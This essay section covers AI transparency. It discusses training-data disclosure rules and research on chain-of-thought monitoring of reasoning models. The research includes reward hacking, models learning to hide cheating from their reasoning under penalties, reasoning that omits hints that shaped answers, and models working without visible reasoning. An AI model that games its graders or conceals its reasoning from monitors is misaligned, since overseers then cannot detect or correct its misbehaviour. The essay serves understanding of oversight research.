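The companies are also secretive about how they build their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and effects. The average score in December 2025 was about 41, down from 58 the year before, but the researchers had changed both the criteria and the list of companies, so the fall doesn't measure secrecy alone. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, while IBM scored 95, which suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business.

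A California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since January 2026. The summary must cover where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued just before the law took effect, arguing that the law would destroy the value of the company's trade secrets without compensation and force the company to speak against its will.

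In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during xAI's lawsuit because the company had not described its supposed secrets specifically enough to show that a summary would reveal them. The ruling was not a final decision on xAI's claims. An Austrian credit bureau had earlier lost on similar grounds. A summary of training data would not explain any particular answer, but it could help outsiders judge whether a model is likely to have learned about a subject or to repeat somebody's private information.

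### What happens when developers grade the reasoning

OpenAI's other reason for secrecy depends on how these models learn. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program grades them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make well-graded attempts more likely. Sometimes an attempt gets a good grade without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might make the code pass its tests without fixing the bug.

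A model's visible reasoning often reveals reward hacking. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had a second language model read the reasoning of a model that was writing code. This caught reward hacking far better than checking only the coding model's actions and outputs, even when the second model was the weaker one.

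Penalising any attempt whose reasoning mentions cheating can teach a model to hide the cheating. The model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not mentioning it, and training reinforces whichever change raises the grade. When Baker and colleagues added such a penalty, the model often went on cheating and stopped writing about it.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use one of Google's own training runs to explain why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached the reasoning as well. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

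| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought hacking was becoming rarer. If the number of hacks rose as much as the signs of hacking did, 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from 112 to about 459. In a comparable run whose grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the grading caused the change.

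A lender can slow gaming by keeping its rule secret, because applicants have to know or guess what it rewards. Training can lead a model to game a rule without any information about the rule, because it strengthens whatever scores well. A developer who wants the model's reasoning to stay informative therefore has to leave it ungraded.

Even that may not be enough. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other ways reasoning can become less informative. For example, the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so habits it learns from graded answers can spread to its reasoning.

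OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear harm but could not rule out effects that are hard to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

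Not all training on the reasoning has to make it less honest. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information,

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R),

where H(Y) is a reader's uncertainty about the output Y and H(Y | R) is what remains after reading the reasoning R. If a model answers yes or no equally often, the reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. Reasoning that always lets her predict the answer removes the whole bit, and irrelevant reasoning removes none. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for different reasons, and it improved all three. The method doesn't penalise any particular content, which is its main attraction. But reasoning can predict an answer without having produced it, so a high value does not prove that the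 reasoning is faithful.

Showing a model's reasoning to customers doesn't change the model, but customers may complain about rude or alarming passages, and the company may then be tempted to train the model to stop writing them. Hiding the reasoning removes that temptation, but so would a firm rule against grading it. OpenAI's argument for hiding it is therefore partly about how the company expects to behave under commercial pressure, which is a reasonable concern.

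### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Ungraded reasoning can be unfaithful as well. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, or an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint.

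Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so it wasn't leaving out the hint to save space.

The researchers also trained a model on tasks where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that would be rewarded. The model learned to use the hint in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six versions of the experiment, it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

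In the addition study, Claude's account of how it did a sum did not describe its actual calculation, but Claude wrote that account after answering. Here the reasoning came before the answer and still left out what had changed it. A lender's model that did the same could discuss income and debts at length without mentioning that the applicant's name had changed its decision. Such reasoning would fall short of the explanation the CJEU requires.

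Reasoning text can be useful despite this result. A model can use a hint without writing out any steps, so the hint need not appear in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) calls reasoning text a useful but imperfect means of oversight that may be fragile, and says it is likely to be most informative on tasks too hard for a model to do without writing anything down. Even incomplete reasoning can reveal a problem to someone who reads enough of it. If a model uses a forbidden fact in 100 applications and mentions it in 25, an auditor who reads the reasoning for all 100 will find out, but a single applicant who reads only their own has a 75% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

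The trust argument has some merit in her case, because several pages of confident reasoning might lead her to accept a wrong answer, as shorter explanations led people to do in experiments. That risk is a reason to add facts she can check rather than withhold any explanation.

### Hard problems solved without writing

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence before producing the next token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read the result back and start a new round of steps. Models therefore need to write out their reasoning on long problems, and the text is likely to contain much of the work. The more a model can do without writing, the less reason there is to expect this.

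Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured this ability on 43 sets of test questions. It expressed the result as the time a person typically needs for a task the model gets right half the time. That time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and had doubled roughly every year since 2019. At that pace, it would have taken more than two years to reach 15 minutes.

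OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon without chain-of-thought reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra answered nearly everything in the tests, and the true figure could be as low as eight minutes or as high as an hour. The same researchers had earlier expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

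The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump in its own tests. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. No model AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take the student more than about six minutes. Recent models were also better at keeping a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

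In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes at OpenAI. Their main finding concerns perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. If a model gives the correct next tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

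(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training could do more without visible reasoning. Some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

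This makes the problem less likely to go away, because lower perplexity is one of developers' main goals. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link. The post also cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the text through the same layers several times. Such a model can take more steps before it has to write anything.

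This strengthens the complexity argument. In 2024, a company that hid its model's reasoning withheld text containing much of the model's work. If a future model can assess a whole loan application without writing anything down, the company will have no such text to withhold, and only methods like tracing could reveal how the model decided. A mathematics score doesn't show that any model can already do this reliably for loans, but 40 minutes is long enough for a person to make many routine decisions.

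The complexity is also partly a choice, and a company that chose a less readable design could hardly call it unavoidable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a developer who turns down a design change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. It adds that other considerations could outweigh readability, since some methods of making models safer may require grading the reasoning. In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholar Christoph Winter (2026) argues that greater capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI.

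### Users, oversight bodies or nobody

Users have a good claim to see a model's raw reasoning when it has made a decision about them, because they can spot wrong facts about themselves, as Glenn Rodríguez did. Software developers who build on a model can also see where it misread their instructions. The objections are that competitors could copy the text, that complaints might lead the company to grade it, and that some readers would trust it too much. None of these is a strong reason to refuse one person the passages about her own application, though together they make a better case against showing everyone all the reasoning by default.

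Oversight bodies avoid most of these problems. They can keep the text confidential, they don't buy the product, and they can compare the reasoning in thousands of cases with what the model did. They could also check whether the summaries are accurate, which users can't do.

Outsiders need access to the full reasoning because companies use it as evidence of safety. *Astra is hard to monitor* says that OpenAI's case for Astra's good behaviour relies heavily on monitoring its reasoning. Yet according to The Stack, OpenAI itself reported that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour. Outsiders who see only summaries can't tell how much that weakens OpenAI's case.

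Some also argue that nobody should read the reasoning, or at least that nobody should act on it. If developers notice an alarming passage and keep changing the training until such passages disappear, they may have graded the reasoning without meaning to. An overseer who finds nothing wrong in unfaithful reasoning may relax when she should not. Both dangers are real, but they are reasons to read the reasoning carefully and combine it with other evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote after Astra's release that this monitoring had "no good substitute now".

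Even if only oversight bodies can read the raw text, the public can still learn something about how well monitoring works. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides successful monitoring into a sequence of five conditions, the last being that the monitor catches the harm, and proposes a measurable indicator for each. If several indicators look bad, the earliest bad one shows where monitoring first failed. A company could publish all five indicators without releasing any reasoning that a competitor might train on.

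In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report this kind of information. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that one of Korbak's co-authors was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI has since published how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without visible reasoning, and draganover wants every leading developer to do the same.
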